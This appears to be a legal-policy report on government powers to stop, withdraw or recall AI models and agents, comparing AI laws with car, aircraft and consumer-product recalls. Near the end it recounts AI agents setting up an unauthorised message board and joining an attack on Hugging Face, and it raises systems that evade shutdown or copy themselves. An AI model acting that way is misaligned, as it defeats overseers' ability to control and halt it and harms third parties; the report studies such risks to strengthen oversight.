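Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has applied since 1 March 2026. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail first. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility for stopping AI in any national law he examined.

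The Vietnamese law gives systems that were already running when it took effect 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, Article 35 lets the authority have any of these systems suspended or shut down if it poses a risk of serious harm. The authority could therefore act on a tester's warning if Heron had been on the Vietnamese market since 2025, but would apparently have to wait for a serious incident if Alder had launched it in April 2026.

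South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has included an emergency shutdown power since 2020. Article 60 allows the head of any central government agency to ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The "request" is binding, as it is under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

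The Korean law does not require companies to build a shutdown mechanism, although the science minister may recommend one. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it belongs to every central agency and no institution has the job of preparing to use it. The lack of a shutdown mechanism may matter little for a model that runs on its provider's own servers. If hospitals in Seoul were under attack, an agency could ask Alder to stop serving Heron, and Alder could do so. It would be less clear which agency should make the request, or what would happen if two agencies disagreed.

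Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, gives the science minister a slower power to order a company, after an investigation, to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties. The act also provides for research into how to carry out the emergency shutdown that agencies can already request under the older law.

China's rules focus on content and services. Under the country's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. The internet regulator can also have other bodies take technical measures against services from abroad. The European Commission has no comparable power to block a general-purpose model.

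A second set of Chinese measures, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI services that interact with people in a human-like way. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and keep the relevant records. Regulators can order a provider that refuses to correct violations to stop the service. This order is a more serious penalty than the fines, which are at most RMB 200,000 even when people's lives or health are harmed.

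### What Perez counted

Perez looked for binding provisions for interrupting an AI system or service. He counted those that let a public authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required developers to build in the ability to stop. He left out duties to report incidents, measures against a single user and general legal remedies. He also left out bills, so the AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress is not included.

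Seven of the forty instruments had such a provision.

| Instrument | Who can order a stop? | When? | What stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission for models, mostly national authorities for systems | When "necessary and appropriate" for models, usually after a risk or breach for systems | Supply of the model or system |
| Vietnam: Law on AI | State agencies | After a serious incident, or on a risk of serious harm for older systems | The system |
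| South Korea: Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | The system |
| South Korea: Framework Act on AI | The science minister | After an investigation finds a breach | The company's supply of the system |
| China: generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators | If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or in serious circumstances | The service |
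| China: human-like AI measures (2026) | Regulators | If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or in serious circumstances | The service |
| California: AI Transparency Act | A court, against a licensee that keeps using the system after losing its licence | After the licensee disables the labelling of AI-generated content | That licensee's use |

Perez counted generously by including the Californian law. Under that law, if a provider learns that a customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but everyone else can keep using the system.

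Only the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law and Korea's older act provide for stopping a running system. The EU provisions are a stop button on high-risk systems, which no public authority has the power to press, and a duty on deployers to suspend use.

The figure of seven in forty depends partly on how Perez divided the material. Thirteen of the forty are laws on companion chatbots from twelve US states, and none requires a company to end a conversation. Counting them as a single entry would have given seven in 28, or 25% instead of about 18%. The forty also include company policies and voluntary standards, which one would not expect to contain binding powers.

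The forty instruments Perez surveyed are all ones whose main purpose is to govern AI. They don't include export controls, the GDPR or the FTC Act, although authorities have used all three to take AI models or services away from the companies that ran them or the people who used them.

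## What do recalls of cars, aircraft and consumer goods teach?

Governments have far more experience with recalls of cars, aircraft and household goods than with recalls of AI models. In the US, companies carry out nearly all recalls of cars and consumer goods without a formal order, largely because they know a regulator could seek one. A model that runs on its provider's servers is easier to recall than most goods, because the provider can reach every copy at once. A downloaded model is harder to recall, because nobody has a list of the people who have it.

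### Who has to act, and when?

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household goods. Under section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the agency "immediately" when it has information reasonably suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The CPSC's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours, but let the company investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. A company that withholds this information risks a civil penalty of up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations.

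The company then negotiates a plan with CPSC staff. Under the Fast Track programme, it stops selling the product and starts a recall within 20 working days of its report. In return, the staff don't make a preliminary finding that the product is defective and hazardous. Customers' lawyers could use such a finding against the company.

If the company refuses to recall the product, the CPSC must bring a case to an administrative law judge before it can order a recall. Either side can appeal to the agency's commissioners, and the company can then challenge their decision in court. If the danger is imminent, the agency can ask a federal court to act sooner.

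Carmakers have to start recalls themselves. Under a 1966 law, a company that decides one of its models has a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify the owners and offer a free repair, a replacement or a refund. If the company denies there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate, hear its arguments and order a recall. Owners may ignore the notice and keep driving the unrepaired car.

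A software update can count as a recall. When Tesla changed Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, without filing a recall, NHTSA asked the company for its "technical and/or legal basis for declining to do so", according to Teslarati. AI providers face no similar rule. If Alder quietly fixed Heron's filters, it would not have to call the change a recall or tell users of its chat app what had gone wrong.

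Aviation law binds whoever operates the aircraft. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, and airlines may fly those aircraft only as the directive allows. In an emergency, the FAA can act without a hearing. An equivalent order about Heron would require the insurer and the student to stop running it, but Article 93 of the EU's AI Act applies only to Alder.

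The AI Act took the words "withdrawal" and "recall" from EU product-safety law. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, companies must keep consumer products traceable, warn customers about dangerous ones and normally let them choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that the AI Act names this regulation as a backstop for AI that the Act does not otherwise cover. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), which analysed the draft Act, predicted that authorities could use such rules to recall an AI system that posed an unreasonable risk.

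For general-purpose models, the AI Act adopted the vocabulary of product recall law but few of its rules. Article 93 gives customers no right to a refund and does not require providers to track copies of their models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act requires the authority to respond to a serious incident with a high-risk system, for example with a recall, but leaves the response to a serious incident with a model to the Commission's discretion.

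### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how a regulator can act before anyone knows the cause of an accident, and what can happen if it waits. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to revise their flight manuals but let the aircraft keep flying. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that if Boeing did not fix the aircraft, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

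On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for doing so, but grounded the aircraft the next day after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the flight had behaved like the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018. The FAA acted on the possibility that the two crashes shared a cause, before investigators had established the cause of the second.

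The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. By then it had published a draft of the required repairs and invited comments. Airlines had to install new flight-control software that stopped one faulty sensor from repeatedly pushing the nose down. They also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and test-fly each aircraft before it carried passengers again. Pilots needed new training.

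The airlines therefore had a published list of conditions to meet, which Anthropic did not have when it negotiated the return of Fable 5.

The FAA's first response also complicates the principle that an authority should choose the mildest measure that works. Revising the manual was mild, but the agency learned from a second crash that it hadn't worked. If the Commission first asked Alder for a new filter, it would need a way to find out quickly whether the filter worked, and should be ready to request a recall if nobody could tell.

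### The Tesla recall that took no cars off the road

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers paying attention. The remedy was a software update, which most cars received over the air. Owners kept their cars and could go on using Autopilot.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died. The agency had enough data on 109 crashes to work out how long the hazard was visible, and in 59 of those an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before the crash.

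NHTSA raised these concerns with Tesla in a series of meetings that began on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall on 12 December. The recall was formally voluntary because NHTSA had not ordered it, but Tesla's filing made clear that the company disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

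The update enlarged the warnings on some models, monitored drivers more strictly and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored the warnings. It reached the cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had fixed 90% of the cars by its first report, in May 2024, and 98.8% by January 2026. The figures come from Tesla, which also reported that none of the two million cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported. That can hardly be right, so some of the 23,728 cars not yet fixed may no longer exist.

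Whether the update made the cars safer is much less clear. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 because of the recall, according to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, and immediately opened a new one into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its doubts:

- Twenty cars had crashed with the update already installed.
- With the cabin camera covered, testers could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.
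- One part of the remedy, a simpler way to turn Autopilot on, was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on and off, even while driving.

The 20 crashes do not show that the update failed, because the agency gave no mileage, so a crash rate can't be calculated. The camera test is better evidence, though it covers only one condition. Fortune (2024) quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, who doubts that any monitoring technology can force drivers to pay attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result, more than two and a half years after it opened the query.

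A completion rate of 98.8% therefore means that nearly every car has the new software, but the software may not work. Similarly, Alder could put a new filter for Heron on all its servers in an afternoon and truthfully report 100% completion while criminals were already getting around the filter.

### Why do companies recall products before anyone orders them to?

Regulators rarely issue formal recall orders. The CPSC announces a few hundred recalls a year but has brought fewer than one case a year, on average, to force a company to carry one out. In 2014, then a record year, car manufacturers made 803 recalls covering about 64 million vehicles. NHTSA credited its own investigations and enforcement with 123 of those recalls, covering about 19 million vehicles. Manufacturers began the rest without that pressure, although the law still required them to report and fix defects.

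A simple calculation shows how a power that an agency rarely uses can have this effect. Suppose recalling a faulty toaster would cost its maker $5 million, and fighting the agency would cost $4 million in legal fees and lost sales. If the company loses, it has to pay for the recall as well. With *p* as the chance of losing, the expected cost of fighting is:

$4 million + *p* × $5 million

This is less than $5 million only if *p* is below 0.2, so the company should recall the toaster unless it thinks it has more than an 80% chance of winning. If the agency could not compel a recall, *p* would be zero, and the company would save money by refusing.

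Publicity can matter more than a recall order. In April 2021, the CPSC publicly warned families with small children to stop using a Peloton treadmill after a child had died. Peloton called the warning misleading, but recalled about 125,000 treadmills less than three weeks later, before the agency had started a case.

A regulator can also put pressure on a company by asking a question. In November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that driverless cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. In an email headed *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the NHTSA official Tanya Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo filed a recall 16 days later, but for a software fix rather than the halt the district had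 requested.

A voluntary recall can bind people who had no part in negotiating it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warns that federal law prohibits anyone from selling a product under a recall agreed with the agency, just as it does for a recall the agency ordered. Customers may still take "voluntary" to mean that the danger is slight, so the EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires companies to leave that word and "precautionary" out of recall notices.

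The same pressure could work on AI providers, perhaps more strongly. The toaster maker can leave its product in people's kitchens while it fights the case, but a recall request from the European Commission to Alder would stay in force even if Alder sued. The pressure would work only if Alder believed that the Commission was willing to request a recall. NHTSA has a long record of investigations and recalls, which the Commission does not yet have for models.

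### How many recalled products come back?

Most people who own a recalled consumer product never respond to the recall. CPSC figures from 2017 put the correction rate at about 6% for products that had already reached consumers, although some people presumably throw a cheap product away without telling anyone. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that about 65% of recalled cars received the repair.

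The share of recalled cars that get repaired depends heavily on the kind of repair. Tesla recalled 487 cars with air bags that might tear, a fault that software cannot fix. It had repaired 25% of them by the first report and 75% after six quarters, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026). For a recall of 1.85 million cars whose software might not detect an open bonnet, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) gives a repair rate of 99.3%.

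These cases suggest that recall completion depends less on how dangerous a product is than on whether its owner has to do anything. If Alder withdraws a model from its own servers, users don't have to do anything, but a student with a downloaded copy has to decide to delete it. The student has less reason to act than a car owner, who at least gets a free repair.

### How well does the comparison fit AI models?

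Recalls work best when the authority can define a defect, find the products and offer their owners a repair or a substitute. AI models meet some of these conditions better than others.

| What helps a recall succeed | Cars | Model on the provider's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard for defects | Safety standards and decades of court cases | No settled standard | No settled standard |
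| Traceable products | Identification numbers and registration records | The provider controls every copy | Nobody has a full list of copies |
| An available repair | New part or software | New filter or version | New version, which people can ignore |
| A safe substitute | Another car, sometimes on loan | Older version or a competitor's model | Another model, if the user wants one |
| A remedy for owners | Free repair, replacement or refund | Depends on the contract | Usually nothing to refund |

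A defect is the hardest of these to define for a model. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal use, including failures caused by foreseeable abuse. Including foreseeable abuse suits AI well, because Alder could not defend Heron merely by saying that criminals had misused it. But every language model sometimes gives a harmful answer. If Heron answered 500 million requests a day and gave a harmful answer to one in a million, it would fail 500 times a day. Whether those failures are significant also depends on how severe they are, since one usable plan for an attack on a hospital might justify a recall, while 500 rude jokes would not.

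Product-safety law often judges risk by a product's intended purpose. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* describes the test for an AI system as whether its risk exceeds what is reasonable for its intended purpose or foreseeable use. A hairdryer has one intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has too many to list, and some of them conflict. For example, Heron's ability to find weaknesses in a hospital's network is useful both to attackers and to the people defending it.

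Even with an established standard, a regulator can take years to decide whether a recall is needed. NHTSA investigated unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas for more than four years before closing the case in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Article 93 has no defect test to delay a recall, but without one Alder is less able to predict what might trigger a recall.

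The clearest advantage of hosted models in a recall is that their copies are easier to find and reach. Waymo's cars are the closest comparison, because the company owns all of them and can change their software without asking anyone. According to NHTSA, when Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in 2026 because they might drive into floodwater, it knew exactly which vehicles were affected.

Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the time, but according to NHTSA it had already restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA says Waymo responded similarly to a problem around motorway construction zones. It first limited motorway driving, decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the cars on 16 June and started returning them to motorways on 25 June. Alder could likewise turn off Heron's ability to write attack code, repair the model and then restore the ability for a few customers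 at a time.

But an update can reach every copy and still not fix the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that every affected Waymo car had received the school-bus update before the company filed the recall. Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

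A model may be even harder to repair. A mechanic can see whether a new air bag is in place, but nobody can test every request that might get past Heron's filters. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* argues that lawmakers should rely mainly on liability instead of product-safety rules, so that companies have a reason to know what went into a model and how to retrain it after a breach of the law. Liability would encourage providers to prepare for repairs, but it would help less in an emergency, because courts usually decide who is liable long after the harm.

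A safe substitute makes it easier to order a recall. US airlines had only 72 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft when the FAA grounded them, and could move many passengers to other planes. Most people using Heron to write emails could switch to another model within minutes, but the insurer would first have to test the replacement on its claims. A substitute may also have the same weakness as the model it replaces, in which case the recall would not reduce the danger.

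Recall law also determines who pays. A carmaker has to provide a free remedy, which gives owners a reason to respond and the company a reason to build safer cars. If Alder recalled Heron, the insurer's right to a refund or to compensation for a day without its claims software would depend on its contract. The law could require providers to refund unused subscriptions, but that would cover only a small part of the insurer's loss.

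*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* proposes licences for downloaded models that would work much like a recall. Traditional open-source licences are generally permanent, but these would let developers require users to install an updated version, accept new restrictions or stop using the model altogether. A hospital or insurer would probably comply, since it would otherwise be using the model without permission. Criminals would ignore the requirement, and the developer might never learn who they were.

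Perez raises a more basic objection to borrowing from older fields. Control over an AI agent is divided among many companies and users, so stopping it in one place may leave it running in another. A sufficiently capable system might also try to avoid being stopped, which no car or aircraft does. The objection is strongest when a model has access to other computers and could copy itself or hand its work to another agent. It is weaker for an ordinary chatbot, which runs only on the provider's servers and can do nothing once the provider stops running it.

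### Does a company have to recall products that it only handles for others?

Amazon has disputed for more than five years whether it must recall goods that other companies sell through its website. Under its Fulfilled by Amazon programme, sellers send goods to Amazon, which stores and delivers them and handles returns. In July 2021, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) brought a case against Amazon over children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules, faulty carbon monoxide detectors, and hairdryers without protection against electrocution.

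US law puts recall duties on distributors but exempts a company that "solely" receives, holds or transports products it does not own. Amazon argued it was only an intermediary, much like a delivery service, according to Consumer Reports' *Amazon refuses to take legal responsibility for consumer safety*. In its court complaint, Amazon (2025) also quoted the agency's former acting chairman as admitting that the statute was "not perfectly clear" about the programme.

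The commissioners unanimously ruled against Amazon in July 2024, in a decision covering more than 400,000 products. They relied on how much Amazon did beyond shipping the products. Consumer Reports quotes their finding that Amazon "exerts extensive control" over the products, from pricing and payment to refunds and recalls.

The agency issued its final order in January 2025, and Amazon sued that March. The two sides then spent months discussing a settlement. Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) lists their other disagreements, including whether the notices and refunds Amazon had already given customers were enough.

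On 24 November 2026, a federal court in Maryland ruled for the CPSC and dismissed Amazon's case. Amazon said it was reviewing its options, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026), and it has 60 days to appeal. The court's order is sealed, according to Cedar News' *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency’s Recall Order* (2026), so other companies may not be able to learn much from its reasoning.

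The law covers only consumer products, so the ruling does not extend to cloud companies that resell AI models. However, the commissioners' test of control would fit a reseller that runs the model on its own machines and bills the customer.

The case also shows that compulsory recall can be slow when a company resists. The court ruled five years and four months after the CPSC brought its complaint. Losing could make Amazon responsible for recalling a vast range of other sellers' goods, so it had more at stake than refunds for some hairdryers. An AI provider might likewise fight a recall it could easily afford, to avoid a precedent that would apply to all its later models.

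Among other points, Amazon and the CPSC disagreed about whether the agency could make refunds depend on proof that customers had destroyed the products. Such proof would be especially unreliable for downloaded models. A customer can prove that a hairdryer is unusable by sending a photograph of its cut cord. If Alder paid students to delete Heron, they could send a screenshot of the empty folder and keep a copy on another disk.

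## Would an order reach resold, fine-tuned and downloaded copies?

An order under the EU's AI Act would bind only the model's provider. Copies held by others would stop running only if the provider could switch them off or get the people running them to do so. The table shows what would happen if the European Commission asked an imaginary company, Alder, to withdraw and recall its model, Heron, in the EU.

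| Copy of Heron | Who would have to act? | Why? | What could keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Alder's own service | Alder | Article 93 | The service outside the EU |
| On a cloud reseller's service | Alder, by telling the reseller to stop | Article 93 binds Alder, but only a contract binds the reseller | The reseller's copy, if the contract allows it |
| An insurer's fine-tuned version on Alder's servers | Probably Alder | Article 93, if the version still counts as Heron | Versions different enough to count as new models |
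| A student's download | Alder, by removing its files and asking people to delete theirs | Article 93 | The student's copy and every other download |
| Alder's internal use | Perhaps nobody | Article 93 covers it only on a disputed reading | Probably all of it |

### Does a reseller have to stop?

Article 93 allows the European Commission to make requests to "providers" and mentions nobody else. A cloud company that sells access to Heron is not its provider, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed.

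Product-safety law often gives distributors duties of their own. The AI Act also has categories for distributors and importers, but Article 3 defines both only in relation to AI systems, not models. A company that only resells Heron therefore seems to have no duty under the Act to stop selling it when the Commission asks Alder for a recall.

Alder would still have to try to stop the resale, since a recall includes any measure that aims to disable a product. If its contract lets it end the resale at once, the reseller must comply or break the contract. If the contract requires six months' notice, the reseller could argue that it may sell Heron for another six months. To fine Alder, the Commission might argue that Alder was negligent to sign a contract without an emergency clause, especially if it signed after August 2026, when providers knew a recall was possible.

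The reseller might also sell its own product built on Heron, such as an office assistant. That product is an AI system and the reseller is its provider, so a national authority could order the product off the market under the separate rules for AI systems. The reseller could still offer plain access to Heron.

### When does a fine-tuned model become someone else's?

If a customer's version of Heron counts as a new model with a new provider, an order against Alder does not cover it. The Act does not specify when that happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power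 used to train the original.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. If Heron has 500 billion parameters and Alder trained it on 20 trillion tokens, its training took:

6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

A customer would therefore become a provider at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Now suppose the insurer fine-tunes Heron on 100 million tokens of claims records:

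6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>8</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations

That is about one 67,000th of the threshold. To reach it, the insurer would need nearly seven trillion tokens, roughly a third as much data as Alder used, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold.

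Customers often don't know how much computing power training the original model took. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines replace the test with a fixed number. This is a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, for a model with systemic risk such as Heron, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models. Oddly, a company that used 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to modify Heron would become a provider if it neither knew nor could estimate how much computing power Alder had used, but not if Alder had told it.

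Suppose a telecoms company trains Heron further with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sells the result as Osprey. The company is now Osprey's provider. The Commission presumes that Osprey has systemic risk because Heron does, so the company takes on the extra duties for such models. A recall of Heron would leave Osprey on the market even if both models could break into hospital networks. To remove Osprey, the Commission would need to make a second request and, unless the case was urgent, give the company its own ten working days to respond.

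The insurer's version is easier to reach because Alder holds the weights. The guidelines generally treat a provider's own later versions as the same model. They add that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. The Commission could therefore treat the insurer's version as Heron, and Alder could disable it along with the original.

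The hardest case is a slightly modified copy on someone else's computer. If the insurer had downloaded Heron and fine-tuned it on its own computers, the modification would fall far below the threshold, and Alder would have no access to the copy. The Commission could make a request only to Alder, which couldn't carry it out.

A small modification can also be dangerous, since someone might remove Heron's safeguards with far less than a third of the compute used to train the original. The one-third test is only an indication, so the Commission could argue that such a change significantly increased the systemic risk and made the person responsible a provider. But a person is a provider only if they also place the model on the market, which a criminal using a private copy doesn't do. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the Court of Justice could define a provider differently.

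### What would an order do about downloads?

Alder could remove the files it had uploaded to a public repository and ask people to delete their copies. Article 93 binds neither the repository nor the student, so the repository would not have to look for copies other people had uploaded, and the student would not have to delete anything. The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 likewise covered only copies the developer controlled.

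Businesses are easier to reach than private users. If the insurer ran its claims assistant on a downloaded copy, a national authority could act against the assistant as an AI system. But the authority would need grounds under the rules for systems. Enforcement could also require separate cases against many companies in many countries, rather than the Commission's single request to Alder.

Alder could reserve a right in Heron's licence to stop all use, as some lawyers have proposed for open models. The Commission's guidelines discourage this for smaller models, because a provider that reserved this right could lose its exemption from some of the Act's paperwork. Under the guidelines, a licence counts as free and open-source only if the provider guarantees not to use its intellectual property rights to restrict use. Safety terms may rule out particular dangerous applications, but a right to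 end every use seems to go further.

Providers of models with systemic risk can't use that exemption anyway, so a revocable licence would cost them nothing under the Act.

### Could Alder keep using Heron itself?

Alder's engineers could probably keep using Heron after an order to withdraw it from the market. A restriction or withdrawal concerns supply to the market, and an engineer who uses Heron to write code for its successor may not count as a customer.

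Companies often use their models internally before anyone else can. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites a May 2026 estimate by the evaluator METR that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. An internal model can also do damage outside the company. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face hack found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

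Recital 97 of the Act exempts a provider's own model from the duties on models if the provider uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it internally for something essential to a product or service, or in a way that affects people's rights in the EU.

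An unreleased model would therefore fall under the Act if Alder used it to screen job applicants in Dublin, or if Alder's public chat app could not run without it. Using the model to develop the next Heron is harder to classify. The Commission could argue that this work is essential to a future product, and Alder could reply that no customer receives anything from it yet.

Pistillo argues more broadly that the Act covers internal use. To be useful inside a company, a model usually needs tools, permissions and an interface, which together make it part of an AI system. The Act treats a system as put into service when a company supplies it for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a provider's model counts as placed on the market once the provider puts a system containing it into service. By this reasoning, giving engineers in Dublin a coding assistant built on an unreleased model would bring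 the model under the Act.

Alder's best reply is in the same recital, which says the duties on models should "in any case" not apply to purely internal processes of the exempt kind. This suggests the exemption still applies after a company builds the model into a system. Pistillo's argument therefore seems strongest for internal uses that the guidelines already cover, and weaker for ordinary research and programming.

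The Act also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Heron wouldn't qualify because Alder sells it, but a model that Alder built only for its own researchers might. Lawyers could still dispute whether developing a commercial product counts as scientific research.

If the Act covers Alder's internal use, a recall fits better than a withdrawal, because it can disable a system that deployers already have, and Pistillo argues that a company using its own system can be a deployer. The Commission could also request mitigation measures under Article 93(1)(b), which doesn't limit them to supply. For example, it could ask Alder to disconnect Heron from the internet during internal work, but only on the basis of an evaluation.

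The Commission would also have to know what Alder was doing. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, warn that companies know far more than regulators about their internal systems, and that one-off compliance checks miss how these systems change. Incident reports may not give regulators the missing information. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

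### What if the provider is outside the EU?

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows that the Act applies to any provider that places models on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If Alder were based in San Francisco, the Commission could still ask it to recall Heron, though probably only within the EU. The customer's location would matter more than the server's, so serving a user in Brazil from a computer in Frankfurt would arguably fall outside the order.

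Under Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission may write to a foreign provider's EU representative instead of the provider, and the representative must cooperate. If the representative is a small firm in Brussels that keeps Alder's documents, it can receive the Commission's request but can't switch off Heron.

The representative is least useful when the provider refuses to comply. If the representative has reason to think Alder is breaking its obligations, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The Commission would learn about the breach but lose its contact in the EU. It could still fine Alder, but collecting the money would be difficult if Alder had no assets there.

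Foreign providers of open-source models don't need a representative in the EU unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission might therefore have nobody in the EU to contact about a smaller open model from abroad, and no effective way to remove it once people had downloaded it.

A provider may also try to keep its model out of the EU. Suppose Alder supplies its model Heron only to a software company in Canada, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in France. The guidelines normally treat Alder as the provider in the EU even though it never dealt with a European customer. If Alder has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including use in products meant for the EU, the Canadian company becomes Heron's provider there instead. The Commission would then address its request to the Canadian company, which could disable its app but not Heron.

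### California's 96-hour rule

California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to act against someone else's copy of its system, but only if the copy doesn't mark content as AI-generated. Providers of widely used generative AI systems must build in this marking function, and their contracts must require any company that licenses a system to keep it.

If Alder learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a design agency has disabled the function in its licensed version of Alder's system, Alder has 96 hours, until 9 a.m. on Friday, to revoke the licence. The agency must then stop using the system. If it doesn't, public lawyers such as the Attorney General can ask a court to order it to stop.

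This places legal duties on both companies, which Article 93 does not do. A similar rule for dangerous models could require Alder to end its resellers' and business customers' licences within a fixed time of a recall, and require those companies to stop using the model. It would work less well against copies that Alder can't trace. California's 96-hour period begins only when the provider discovers the change, and revoking a licence doesn't disable software on someone else's computer.

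### Where can someone stop a running agent?

An order to disable a model may not stop an AI agent that uses it. Perez describes agents as language models combined with tools, sensors, login credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users. Each part can be a place to interrupt the agent.

Suppose the insurer replaces its claims assistant with an agent that approves and pays small claims. Alder can stop answering the agent's requests to Heron. The insurer can shut down the software that runs the agent, and its cloud company can turn off the machine it runs on. The bank can cancel the credentials the agent uses to make payments.

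These stops have different effects. If Alder disables Heron, the insurer's software might switch automatically to another company's model and keep paying claims. If the bank cancels the credentials, the payments stop, but the agent can still email customers promising them money.

In the Hugging Face case, an authority would not at first have known which provider to order to stop. Perez recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through a message board they had set up without permission, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

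Perez therefore proposes a legal duty to preserve the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone can do so. He also wants authorities to have emergency power over the infrastructure agents run on. In the EU, such a power could let the Commission order the cloud company to turn off Heron, which it can't do under Article 93. The power would still not reach a student's home computer, and shutting down a large cloud service could also interrupt many harmless customers.

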